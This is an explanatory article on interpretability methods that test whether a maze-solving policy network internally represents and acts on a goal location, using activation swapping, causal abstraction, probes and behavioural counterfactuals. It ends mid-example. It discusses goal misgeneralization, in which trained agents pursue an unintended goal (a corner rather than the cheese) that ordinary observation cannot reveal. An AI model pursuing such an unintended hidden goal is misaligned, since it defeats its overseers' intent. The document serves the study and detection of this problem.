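# Testing whether a policy network acts on a goal location by swapping activations between episodes

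## What does it mean to say that a network acts on a goal location?

A policy network is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a probability for each action an agent could take next. People tend to explain such an agent's actions by its goal, saying, for example, that a mouse turned left because the cheese was on the left. This is a causal claim, and researchers can test it inside the network. They record the network's internal numbers in a run with the goal in one place, copy some of them into a run with the goal in another place, and check whether the agent's next action changes as the claim predicts.

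### The mouse and the cheese

A common example is a mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained policy networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that actions leading to reward become more probable. An episode is one run through one maze, from the starting square until the run stops. At each step, the network received an image of the maze. In one version of the task, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent is still skilled at navigating mazes but pursues the wrong goal.

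Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of this kind that was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 region. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and 3.5 million parameters, which are the weights set by training. Each layer computes numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the action probabilities. The numbers in between are the network's activations, which change with every image, while the parameters stay fixed once training ends. About halfway through the network there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 × 16.

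Mini and colleagues treat these activations as a function of the maze layout and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. These three variables are also enough for a simple model of the agent.

### A causal model of the mouse

A causal model, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it, is a set of variables, each with its possible values, plus a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with everything else held still, can change the second. The model of the mouse has four variables:

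- G, the goal location, which is the square with the cheese on it
- P, the agent's position, also a square
- M, the maze layout, which marks each square as wall or open
- A, the action, here the one to which the network gives the highest probability

The first three are the parents of the fourth:

A = f(G, P, M)

This is called the high-level model because it leaves out layers and weights. G is its goal variable. For a mouse that is good at finding cheese, f could find the shortest open path from P to G through M and return its first step. All three inputs matter. If the cheese is four squares to the right with a wall in between, the correct first step may well be down.

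An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its mechanism with a constant, and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular episode if one variable had had a different value. For example, if the mouse is at a fork and the cheese is at the end of the left branch, f returns "left". If we then keep P and M the same but set G to the end of the right branch, f returns "right".

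If the agent is simulated, one can also run the counterfactual and observe the result. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that rewinds an episode to a chosen step, changes something, and lets the agent continue from there. A behavioural counterfactual is what the agent does when one feature of its environment changes and the rest stays the same. If the real mouse also turns right once the cheese is on the right, the model has passed one test.

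### Four networks that make the same moves

Suppose that the cheese sat in exactly the same corner square in every training maze. Then four quite different networks could make the same move at every step of training:

- The absolute-location network computes the square the cheese is on, say column 20, row 12. Later layers combine this with the mouse's square and the walls to find a path.
- The displacement network computes how far the cheese is from the mouse, say 7 squares right and 5 up. It has no separate record of the cheese's own square.
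- The direct network turns the image into an action without computing the cheese's location in either form. One can picture an enormous table with a move for every image.
- The corner network heads for the top right, and the cheese makes no difference to its output.

No amount of watching the mouse in the training mazes would expose the corner network, but moving the cheese does, because the mouse still goes to the corner. Déletang and colleagues measured this kind of difference with two agents in a T-shaped maze, where a reward pill lay at the end of one arm. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor, grass or sand, always indicated which side the pill was on, while agent B trained with mixed combinations. When the researchers only observed the agents in mazes where floor and pill went together, each turned left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When they set the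 pill's side independently of the floor, agent B still turned left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because it had been following the floor.

The absolute-location, displacement and direct networks are harder to tell apart. If each makes the right move in every possible maze, they all compute the same function from images to actions. They then differ only in how they compute it, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

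Real networks make mistakes, which can give clues about how they work. Suppose we train a network with the cheese always near the top right, then test it with the cheese in the middle of the maze and the mouse below and to the left of it. The cheese's square is new, but its displacement from the mouse is similar to ones that occurred in training as the mouse approached the corner. A displacement network might therefore reach the cheese where an absolute-location network fails. A direct network that really was a table would fail on any image missing from the table. These clues are fairly weak, because an absolute-location network with better training would also reach the cheese, and a network can fail for reasons unrelated to how it encodes the cheese's location.

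When the mouse takes one step to the right, the location stored in the absolute-location network stays at column 20, row 12, while the value stored in the displacement network drops from 7 right to 6 right. The high-level model describes the behaviour of both networks equally well, because the displacement is G minus P. But a model with displacement as its variable would be closer to what the displacement network computes.

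Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take something like the direct network seriously. They point out that cheese-seeking can look the same in systems built in very different ways, and they argue that an agent need not represent its goal to reach it. Their evidence includes a neuroscience finding that mice encode their progress through a task. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. That classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

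That conclusion seems too quick for the maze question. Their classifiers found no signature common to the weights of many separately trained networks, but a particular network could still encode the cheese's location in its activations, in a place specific to that network. Each network has to be tested separately to find out.

### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to judge whether a network acts on a goal location: what the agent does, what they can decode from its activations, and what changes when they change the activations.

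The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the cheese's square from a layer's activations, that layer contains information about G.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used all three kinds of evidence on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent did better with extra computing time before its moves, which hinted at planning, though learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. The researchers then trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than probes on the raw board, which suggests that the agent, rather than the probe, had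 worked out the plan. When the researchers altered the activations that represented the plan, the agent formed and carried out a different one.

Comparison with the raw board is much less useful for a goal location than for a plan, because the cheese, unlike a plan, is visible in the image. A probe can locate the cheese from any layer that preserves enough of the image. This includes the early layers of the corner network, which may pass the cheese's pixels along before later layers discard them. A probe on those early layers could recover G almost perfectly, even though G has no effect on the network's action. Decoding therefore cannot rule out even the corner network, although a simple behavioural test can.

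Trained networks also show this gap between decoding and use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to count objects in simple pictures without error. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing an object recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement could flip the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

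The study covers one trained network and 20 pairs of images. Replacing one patch may leave the answer unchanged because other patches hold the same information, so the late patches could matter jointly even if no single one does. The result does show that a probe's accuracy is not enough to conclude that the network uses the information the probe decodes.

Work on other networks supports this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the internal features that a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Deleting features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's answers much more often than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. So some of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the output.

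Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a language model as the agent and could decode the goal's rough position in a grid from the activations of a single layer. In tests they call preliminary, replacing activations at that kind of site, one layer at a time, did not change the agent's moves. The goal may still affect the moves through more widely distributed activations, but the probe's success alone is no reason to think it affects them through the activations that were decoded.

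### A summary of behaviour or a fact about the computation

On one view, behaviour alone determines whether a system has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score, which measures how much better the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a particular goal predicts its choices than a uniform guess does. For example, if a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. A uniform guess gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69.

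The absolute-location, displacement and direct networks score the same on this measure whenever they behave the same. That is appropriate for someone who only wants to predict the mouse in familiar mazes. In all three cases, moving the cheese also causes the action to change, but this causal relation is between the maze and the mouse's action, and it can hold whether or not anything inside the network plays the role of G.

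Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. For part of the network to represent the cheese's location, that part must carry information about where the cheese is, and the network must use that information to choose its action. It must also be possible for the part to be wrong, so that it stands for one square while the cheese is on another, and the mouse goes to the wrong place. A probe can test only the first condition. Testing the other two requires changing the activations and observing what the mouse does.

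For "the goal's location causes the action" to be true of the network's computation as well as a good summary of its behaviour, a reasonable first requirement is that some set of activations stands in for G. If we give those activations the values they would have had with the cheese on another square, and leave the image as it is, the mouse should make the move that f returns for that other square. The set also has to be selective. Copying every activation in a layer would redirect the mouse in the direct network too, because it amounts to showing the network a different image. To count as the goal variable, the activations must carry the cheese's location, and replacing them must not change the network's information about the mouse's position or the walls.

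## How is a model of an agent's goal fitted from its behaviour?

Before anyone can look for activations that stand in for G, they need a model that predicts how the mouse's move depends on G. Researchers get one by experiment. For the mouse, the procedure has four steps:

1. Place the mouse on a square in a maze and record the probability that the network gives to each action.
2. Move the cheese to another square, leave the walls and the mouse where they are, and record the probabilities again.
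3. Repeat this for many cheese squares, mouse squares and mazes.
4. Fit a function that predicts the action from G, P and M on some of the mazes, then measure its accuracy on the others.

The first two steps together give one behavioural counterfactual. Psychologists run a similar test on animals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that has learned to find water at one place in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after very little new training, psychologists take this as evidence that it has a goal rather than just a habit.

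One can also record a whole path instead of a single action. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese on each open square of a maze in turn and multiplied the probabilities of the actions along the shortest path from the start to that square. For a path of t steps, they took the t-th root of this product so that long paths would not score lower just for being long. A four-step path with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.78. Across 100 mazes, squares scored higher with the cheese on them than with no cheese in the maze, so the location of the cheese does affect where this network steers the mouse.

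The timing of a goal change within an episode matters because an agent's position can carry information about the goal. Déletang and colleagues built a T-shaped maze in which the floor near the start indicated which end held the reward, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. An agent with internal memory and an agent without it both reached the correct end almost every time. They then pushed each agent to the opposite wall partway along. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but the probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107 for one cue and 0.004 for the other, because it had been following the wall. If an experimenter moves the goal halfway through an episode, such an agent may keep heading for the old goal. This problem doesn't apply to the maze network, which sees the whole maze at every step.

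Without a simulator, researchers have to infer the counterfactual from knowledge of similar agents. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones. For an unknown agent that took a red pill in one room, they calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would also have taken the red pill in the other room. That figure is reliable only if the unknown agent resembles one of the two they trained.

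### Why watching the agent is not enough

Even a large record of ordinary episodes cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that seeks the corner if the cheese is in the corner in every episode. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. In such a maze, a perfect corner-seeker earns as much reward as a perfect cheese-seeker.

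They also prove that training may not determine which goal a policy learns. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the two goals, and that training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training might find a policy that heads for the corner in every maze. For instance, if one maze in a thousand distinguishes the goals, such a policy's average reward is at most 0.001 below the best possible.

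The agents in the grass and sand maze show what observation misses. Déletang and colleagues compare two probabilities that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left:

P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

Both sums run over the two types of floor, and "do" means that the experimenter has set the pill's side. In the mazes that agent A trained on, only one type of floor accompanied a left-hand pill, so the first sum has a single term, the 0.996 that the researchers observed. The second sum includes both floors, which is why intervening lowered the probability to 0.536. If the two floors are equally common, agent A went left for a left-hand pill on the other floor with a probability of only about 0.08. When the researchers set the floor instead of the pill, agent A's choice followed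 the floor with a probability of at least 0.987, while agent B's stayed close to chance.

An agent can also partly succeed when the goal is moved. In another of their experiments, an agent trained in a square room where the reward was always in the southern quadrant, and it collected the reward there with probability 0.965. When the researchers moved the reward, the probability fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. An agent that had trained with rewards all over the room collected the reward with probability at least 0.985 in every quadrant. A model of the first agent therefore has to include where the goal is relative to the training region, and a single average over all positions would hide the differences between quadrants.

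*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a more general limit. The proof assumes that an agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will turn out best, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it. In the paper's example, a medical AI picks one of two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences, and two possible internal models agree on every frequency an observer could measure. If another drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a set value, the expected benefits of the first and second treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, but 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the observer cannot know which treatment the AI will choose. The theorem states when an observer can at least rule out one of the options, which is easier if the value set by the intervention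 was already common in the observed data. For the mouse, this suggests that predictions will be safest for cheese locations similar to those already tried.

### The choice between cheese and corner

The most detailed behavioural study of this kind, by Mini and colleagues, used the network trained with cheese in the top right 5 × 5 region. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes, with the cheese anywhere. These mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. The path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner usually begin together, and the square where they separate is called the decision square. The researchers discarded mazes where the cheese lies on the path to the corner, since these have no decision square, and mazes with cheese in the training region. This left 5,239 runs.

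The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers asked whether features of the maze could predict when. They used logistic regression, which models the probability p of reaching the cheese as

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

where the x's are features and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. A negative coefficient means that a larger value of the feature makes reaching the cheese less likely. They started with 11 features, most of them distances, and fitted each alone. Six predicted better than always answering "cheese", and all six had negative coefficients. Three of them made up the final model, which was right in 82.4% of the mazes held out from fitting. The table gives its coefficients, its accuracy after the removal of each distance, and the signs that the researchers found when they fitted the same model to 13 networks, each trained with the cheese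 in a region of a different size.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it | Sign in 13 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% | negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% | negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% | negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

So the mouse is more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese is near the corner and near the decision square. The model still makes wrong predictions in 17.6% of mazes, down from 28.6%.

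The individual coefficients are less reliable than the overall accuracy because the distances are correlated. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square also tends to be far from it in a straight line, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. When two features rise and fall together, regression can't easily separate their effects. The variance inflation factor measures this problem. For two features with correlation r, it is 1/(1 − r²), or about 4.65 here, and values above 4 are a common warning sign. With all six distances in the model, two of the variance inflation factors exceeded 100, and the number of steps from the cheese to the top right square got a coefficient of +1.142, although its coefficient was negative when fitted alone. Taken literally, the positive coefficient would mean that the mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when the path from the cheese to the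 top right square is longer.

The researchers kept the three distances whose signs remained stable across 2,000 random splits of the data. Two of the researchers, Peli and Alex, published a longer and more cautious account of the statistics than the paper's. It reports a few sign changes for the distance between cheese and corner when they fitted random subsets of the features, whereas the paper reports none. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square did not reduce accuracy. They call their procedure non-rigorous and regard the evidence for that distance as weak. Another member of the team, monte m, plotted the success rate against the cheese's position relative to the corner and found a clear but non-linear relationship. He or she added that this was not direct evidence of causality.

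Peli and Alex got better causal evidence by editing mazes by hand. They lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping all the straight-line distances the same, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the first move at the decision square because a longer path gives a mouse that picks its moves at random from the network's probabilities more chances to go wrong, so it could reach distant cheese less often even if its preference for cheese were unchanged. The regression is open to this objection because its outcome was arrival at the cheese.

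### A second variable

These results rule out the simplest version of the high-level model, in which f returns the first step of the shortest path to the cheese. That model predicts that the mouse always goes for the cheese. A model with the corner as its fixed goal does worse still. The fitted model needs another variable, a selector S, which takes the value "cheese" or "corner":

- S depends on the distances, and is more likely to be "cheese" when they are short.
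- T, the target, is G if S is "cheese" and the top right corner if S is "corner".
- A = f(T, P, M), the first step of the shortest path from the mouse to the target.

This is still an approximation, since in some mazes the mouse reaches neither place. But it changes how we should interpret a behavioural counterfactual, because moving the cheese changes G and, by changing the distances, may also change S. Suppose the cheese is five squares up a side branch and the mouse turns towards it. If we then move the cheese to the far end of a long branch and the mouse carries on to the corner, the goal-only model has failed, but the model with a selector may have predicted this.

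The selector may be only a by-product of simpler preferences. For example, the mouse might assign one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discount each by a constant factor for every step needed to reach it. Its choice would then vary only with the numbers of steps. Peli and Alex argue that the straight-line distances are evidence against this, especially the distance between cheese and corner. They suspect that the network contains several competing rules of thumb whose influence depends on the situation. But they also describe a somewhat richer set of fixed preferences that might fit, in which the mouse gains value on every turn from being near the corner, and they had not tested it. Statistics on one square per maze also can't show whether the network chooses once or chooses again at every step, perhaps with a different result.

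### Learning the variable from perturbed actions

Peli and Alex arrived at their candidate distances partly by watching videos of the mouse. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, have a method that learns the high-level variable from data. It leaves the goal where it is and perturbs the agent's actions. At each step, the method adds a small random shift to the action that the policy chose, and the environment responds to the shifted action. The states, actions and rewards of the whole episode form a detailed causal model with a great many variables. The method compresses it into a model with two:

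Y = αZ + noise

Y is the total reward, and Z is a single cause that the method has to find. The method learns one function that computes Z from the episode's states and actions, and another that converts the many small shifts into one shift of Z. Perturbing the detailed episode and then computing Z and Y should give the same result as shifting Z directly in the small model. The training objective penalises differences between the resulting distributions. To keep Z readable, the researchers build it as a sum of contributions from each variable at each time step, which they can plot as a heatmap.

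The task of swinging a pendulum upright is symmetrical, but the heatmap for one policy showed that it did better when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left. The mean rewards were −28.01 and −30.38, according to slides for *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* by Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026). For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the method identified swinging the arm forward too early as a cause of low reward.

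Z is provably unique, apart from its scale and zero point, if a solution exists for which the two routes agree exactly under every possible shift. The proof also requires that noise is simply added in the detailed model, along with some technical conditions. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact solution exists for one narrower class of models, with Gaussian noise and a restricted form of dependence between causes and rewards, and they expect exact solutions to exist outside this class too. They also conjecture that if the shifts leave part of the possible range untried, infinitely many choices of Z could satisfy the main part of their objective equally well. Every experiment uses a finite number of shifts, so the uniqueness result doesn't directly apply to the pendulum or the robot.

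Another limitation is that Z captures what makes the reward go up or down, which may not be what the policy is aiming for. For example, a mouse that seeks the corner might sometimes reach the cheese only because an action was perturbed. Its reward depends on reaching the cheese, so Z would probably reflect closeness to the cheese, even though the cheese doesn't affect the network's choice of actions. The method also uses only states, actions and rewards, not activations, so its evidence is behavioural, like the regression's.

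### What a perfect fit would leave open

Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh showing that experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The agent must act optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must see everything and be able to design those environments. The maze network neither acts optimally nor generalises perfectly. Even a model that predicted its every move would leave some doubt about what G stands for. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. One could test for that by adding a yellow object that isn't cheese, but the cheese will always have another property that needs a similar test.

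A perfect fit would also not show which mechanism the network uses, because several mechanisms could produce the same moves in every maze. The absolute-location, displacement and direct networks would all still be candidates, and each could select its target in different ways. A network might always encode the cheese's location and select later whether to use it, or it might encode only the selected target. It might also have no separate selector, with one group of activations favouring moves towards the cheese, another favouring moves towards the corner, and the stronger group determining the move.

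They differ in what should happen when someone copies activations from one episode into another. Suppose that the network has one set of activations for G and another for S, as a literal reading of the fitted model implies. Then the model makes these predictions:

- **Same maze, different cheese square.** If we copy the G activations from an episode with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse should take the first step towards that other square, as long as the selector still picks the cheese. If both squares lie in the same direction, the action should not change, so such a pair cannot show whether the copy had any effect.
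- **Different maze, same cheese square.** Copying the G activations should change nothing, because G has the same value in both episodes.
- **Cheese far away in the other episode.** If the selector gets its distances from the G activations, copying them may send the mouse to the corner. If it gets them from elsewhere in the network, the mouse should head for the distant square.
- **Selector only.** If we copy the S activations from an episode in which the mouse chose the corner, the mouse should turn towards the corner even though the G activations still encode the cheese's real square.

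Copying the activations that encode the goal into an episode with the mouse in a different place can show whether they encode the cheese's absolute location or its displacement from the mouse. For example, the first episode might have the mouse in column 5 of a straight corridor and the cheese in column 9, and the second might have the mouse in column 12. After the copy, the mouse in the second episode should go left, towards column 9, if the activations encode the cheese's square, and right, towards column 16, if they encode "4 squares to the right". In the direct network, no set of copied activations would have either effect, except perhaps by accident.

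## How are activations swapped between episodes, and how is the result scored?

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, researchers run the network on one episode, the base, but overwrite some of its activations with those it computed in another episode, the source. The overwritten activations are called the site. If a site holds the goal's location, the network should act in the base episode as though the goal were where it was in the source.

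*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it first computes x + y at one site and then adds z. Given (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but replace the activation at that site with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), it should add 9 to 3 and output 12. This is a strict test because 12 isn't the correct sum for either input. If the site held the final sum instead, the network would output 15.

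### Swapping the goal in the maze

The model of the mouse needs one small addition before it can make such predictions. In A = f(G, P, M), the goal location comes straight from the maze, and a swap leaves the maze and its image alone. We therefore add an internal variable, G′, which copies G in every ordinary episode, and let the action depend on the copy: A = f(G′, P, M). The model's predictions about behaviour stay the same, but we can now ask what happens if G′ takes its value from another episode while the cheese stays put. The test has six steps:

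1. Choose a base and a source episode with the cheese on different squares.
2. Run the network on the source image and store the activations at the site.
3. Start the network on the base image. When the computation reaches the site, overwrite its activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the action that now has the highest probability.
5. Work out the action that the high-level model predicts, and compare the two.
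6. Repeat this for many pairs of episodes.

If N is the network, L the site, b the base and s the source, a swap succeeds when

N(b; L ← s) = f(G_s, P_b, M_b)

The left side is the action after the swap. The right side is the first step from the mouse's square in the base towards the cheese's square in the source, following the corridors of the base maze.

A swap can also copy several sites at once, each from its own source episode. Using the fitted model's selector, one could take the cheese's location from one episode and the choice between cheese and corner from another. The model would predict the result of this swap too.

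### When a small model is a correct account of a network

One successful swap may be luck. The formal theory states what would have to hold in every case.

It starts from an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a site. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues give in *Causal Abstraction*, no two sites overlap, and the account ignores any activations that belong to no site. Each site also has a translation, τ, which turns the activations there into a value of the variable. For the goal variable, τ would turn a list of numbers into a square. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network N under this alignment if

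τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x))

for every input x and every intervention i on the sites. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it finish and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the high-level model. The results must always agree.

Nobody knows τ in advance for a site inside the network, so Geiger and colleagues construct it from ordinary runs. They map the site's activations in each episode to the value that the high-level variable has in that episode. This fails if the same activations occur in two episodes where the variable has different values. For example, suppose a site holds the displacement of the cheese from the mouse. With squares written as (column, row), the site has the same activations when the mouse is at (1, 1) and the cheese is at (3, 1) as when the mouse is at (3, 3) and the cheese is at (5, 3). Those activations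 would have to map to both (3, 1) and (5, 3), so no alignment can pair this site with the cheese's location. In a large trained network, activations hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers need swaps to expose the contradiction.

A network can behave perfectly and still fail the test. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. Its two inputs are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two activations,

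h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose that the high-level model has one variable for each input, and that we pair the first with h₁ and the second with h₂. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first variable should turn the answer to "true", because both variables would then be 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

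That single failure refutes exact abstraction under this alignment, but another alignment works. Each input is stored in a mixture of h₁ and h₂, and if we swap those mixtures instead of the individual activations, every prediction is correct. A negative result therefore applies only to the site tested, and researchers often train a method to search for a better one.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

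Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair, so researchers usually report how often it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the action after the swap matches the high-level model's prediction. For n pairs,

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = f(G_s, P_b, M_b)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The tiny network has four inputs and so 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Working through them all shows that the failure above is the only one, which gives an IIA of 15/16, or 94%.

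*Causal Abstraction* attributes IIA to a paper on training networks to have a chosen causal structure. If the base and the source are the same episode, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to the ordinary accuracy of the high-level model on the network's behaviour. If the episodes differ, IIA can differ greatly from behavioural accuracy. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a language network learned a logic task using extra training examples derived from a causal model. It performed excellently on the task, but its IIA was very low because the extra examples had changed only the network's inputs.

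IIA is an average, so different patterns of failure can produce the same score. Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a stricter measure. They took 1,000 examples of a language task, ran swaps on all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap succeeded in both directions. Suppose there are ten episodes and 18 of the 90 swaps between different episodes fail, so IIA is 80%. If one odd episode causes all the failures, the other nine form a consistent group, and the high-level model would describe the network well in nine episodes out of ten. If swaps fail only between neighbours in a list of the episodes, the largest consistent group has five members, and the model would describe the network well in only half the episodes.

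### Two answers to compare with

So far, a patch has counted as successful if the patched action matches f(G_s, P_b, M_b), the high-level model's prediction. Researchers can also compare the patched action with a behavioural counterfactual, which is the action the unpatched network takes after they move the goal itself. For this run, they keep the mouse and walls as in the base episode and put the cheese where it was in the source episode. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses a causal model to generate the counterfactual behaviour, but with a simulated agent, researchers can record it from the network itself.

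Comparing with the high-level model tests both whether the site carries the goal's location and whether f correctly describes how the network uses it, so a failure could mean that either assumption is wrong. Comparing with the moved-goal run doesn't require f. It tests whether changing the site has the same effect on this network as changing the maze, including any mistakes the network makes.

The fitted model of the mouse shows why the difference matters. Suppose we use the simplest f, in which the mouse always goes for the cheese, and copy the site from an episode with very distant cheese. The patched mouse heads for the corner, so the swap fails when scored against f. But if the unpatched mouse also heads for the corner when the cheese is really that far away, the swap has reproduced the network's own behaviour, and the fault is in f, which needs the selector. It would be more suspicious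 if the patched mouse went for the distant cheese when the unpatched mouse would not, because the swap would then match f by making the network do something it doesn't do on its own.

The moved-goal run is also useful when an action is a set of numbers instead of a choice among four directions. *STAGE* (2026) reports a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a network that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In 100 examples with the target changed, the researchers copied activations at one layer and measured the distance between the resulting movement and the movement for the new target. Only 37% of the swaps reduced this distance, and the average rose from 1.290 without the swap to 1.344 with it.

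For discrete actions, the full probabilities show effects that IIA misses. If a swap raises the probability of "right" from 2% to 48% but "down" remains slightly more likely, the swap counts as a complete failure under IIA. A site with a low IIA may therefore still have a partial effect.

### Goal-only pairs

Goal-only pairs, in which the base and the source differ only in where the goal is, are the natural place to start. The mouse and the walls are the same in both, so any difference between the activations comes from the goal, and a swap cannot bring in the wrong mouse position or maze. The source is also identical to the moved-goal episode, so no third run is needed.

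This last property is also their weakness. Write the network as two halves, with g computing a layer from the image and h computing the action from that layer:

N(x) = h(g(x))

If we run the network on the base episode and copy in the complete layer from the source episode, the second half receives g(s) and returns h(g(s)), which is N(s), so the patched network repeats the source action. In a goal-only pair, that is the action we wanted. If f also predicts the source episode correctly, the swap counts as a success regardless of how the network works internally. The direct network, which has no separate record of the goal, would pass every time.

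Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove the same result for language models in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Copying a complete layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided that later computation uses nothing from earlier layers and that the two inputs line up position by position. For this to hold in an agent, the values carried by any shortcut connection or memory that bypasses the layer would also have to come from the source episode.

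The proof does not extend to part of a layer, such as the activations at one word. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two versions of a movie review differed in two words. Copying the activations at either word alone, in an early layer, moved the model's answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. In another model, copying the activations at both words moved the answer about 120% as far as replacing the entire review. The patched run mixes two inputs, and the mixture can push the output further than either input does alone.

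A complete layer passes because it contains everything, but a much smaller site can also pass just because it contains the decision. Near the end of a policy network, some activations may encode "go right" and nothing about cheese, and copying them from a source episode in which the mouse went right will make it go right in the base episode. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar result in language models that work on files by issuing commands. Just before the model wrote its command, copying activations along a single direction estimated from differences between actions had most of the effect of copying the model's complete state. Directions estimated for the state of the task recovered at most 0.02 of the effect.

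### A mixed pair, worked through

Telling these sites apart requires a source that differs from the base in something besides the goal. In a mixed pair, the agent's position or the maze layout differs too. Here is one on a 5 × 5 grid, with rows counted upward. A is the agent, G is the goal and # is a wall.

```
        Base                  Source

5   .  .  .  .  .         .  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  #  #  .         .  .  .  .  .
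3   .  .  A  .  .         .  .  .  .  G
2   .  .  .  .  .         .  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  G  .  .         .  .  .  .  A

    1  2  3  4  5         1  2  3  4  5
```

In the base, the agent is at (3, 3) and the goal is at (3, 1), so the correct action is down. In the source, the agent is at (5, 1), the goal is at (5, 3) and there are no walls, so the correct action is up. We run the base and copy a site from the source. What the agent does next depends on what the site carries:

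- If the site carries the goal's absolute location, the agent now heads for (5, 3). It is already in row 3 and nothing is in the way, so it goes **right**.
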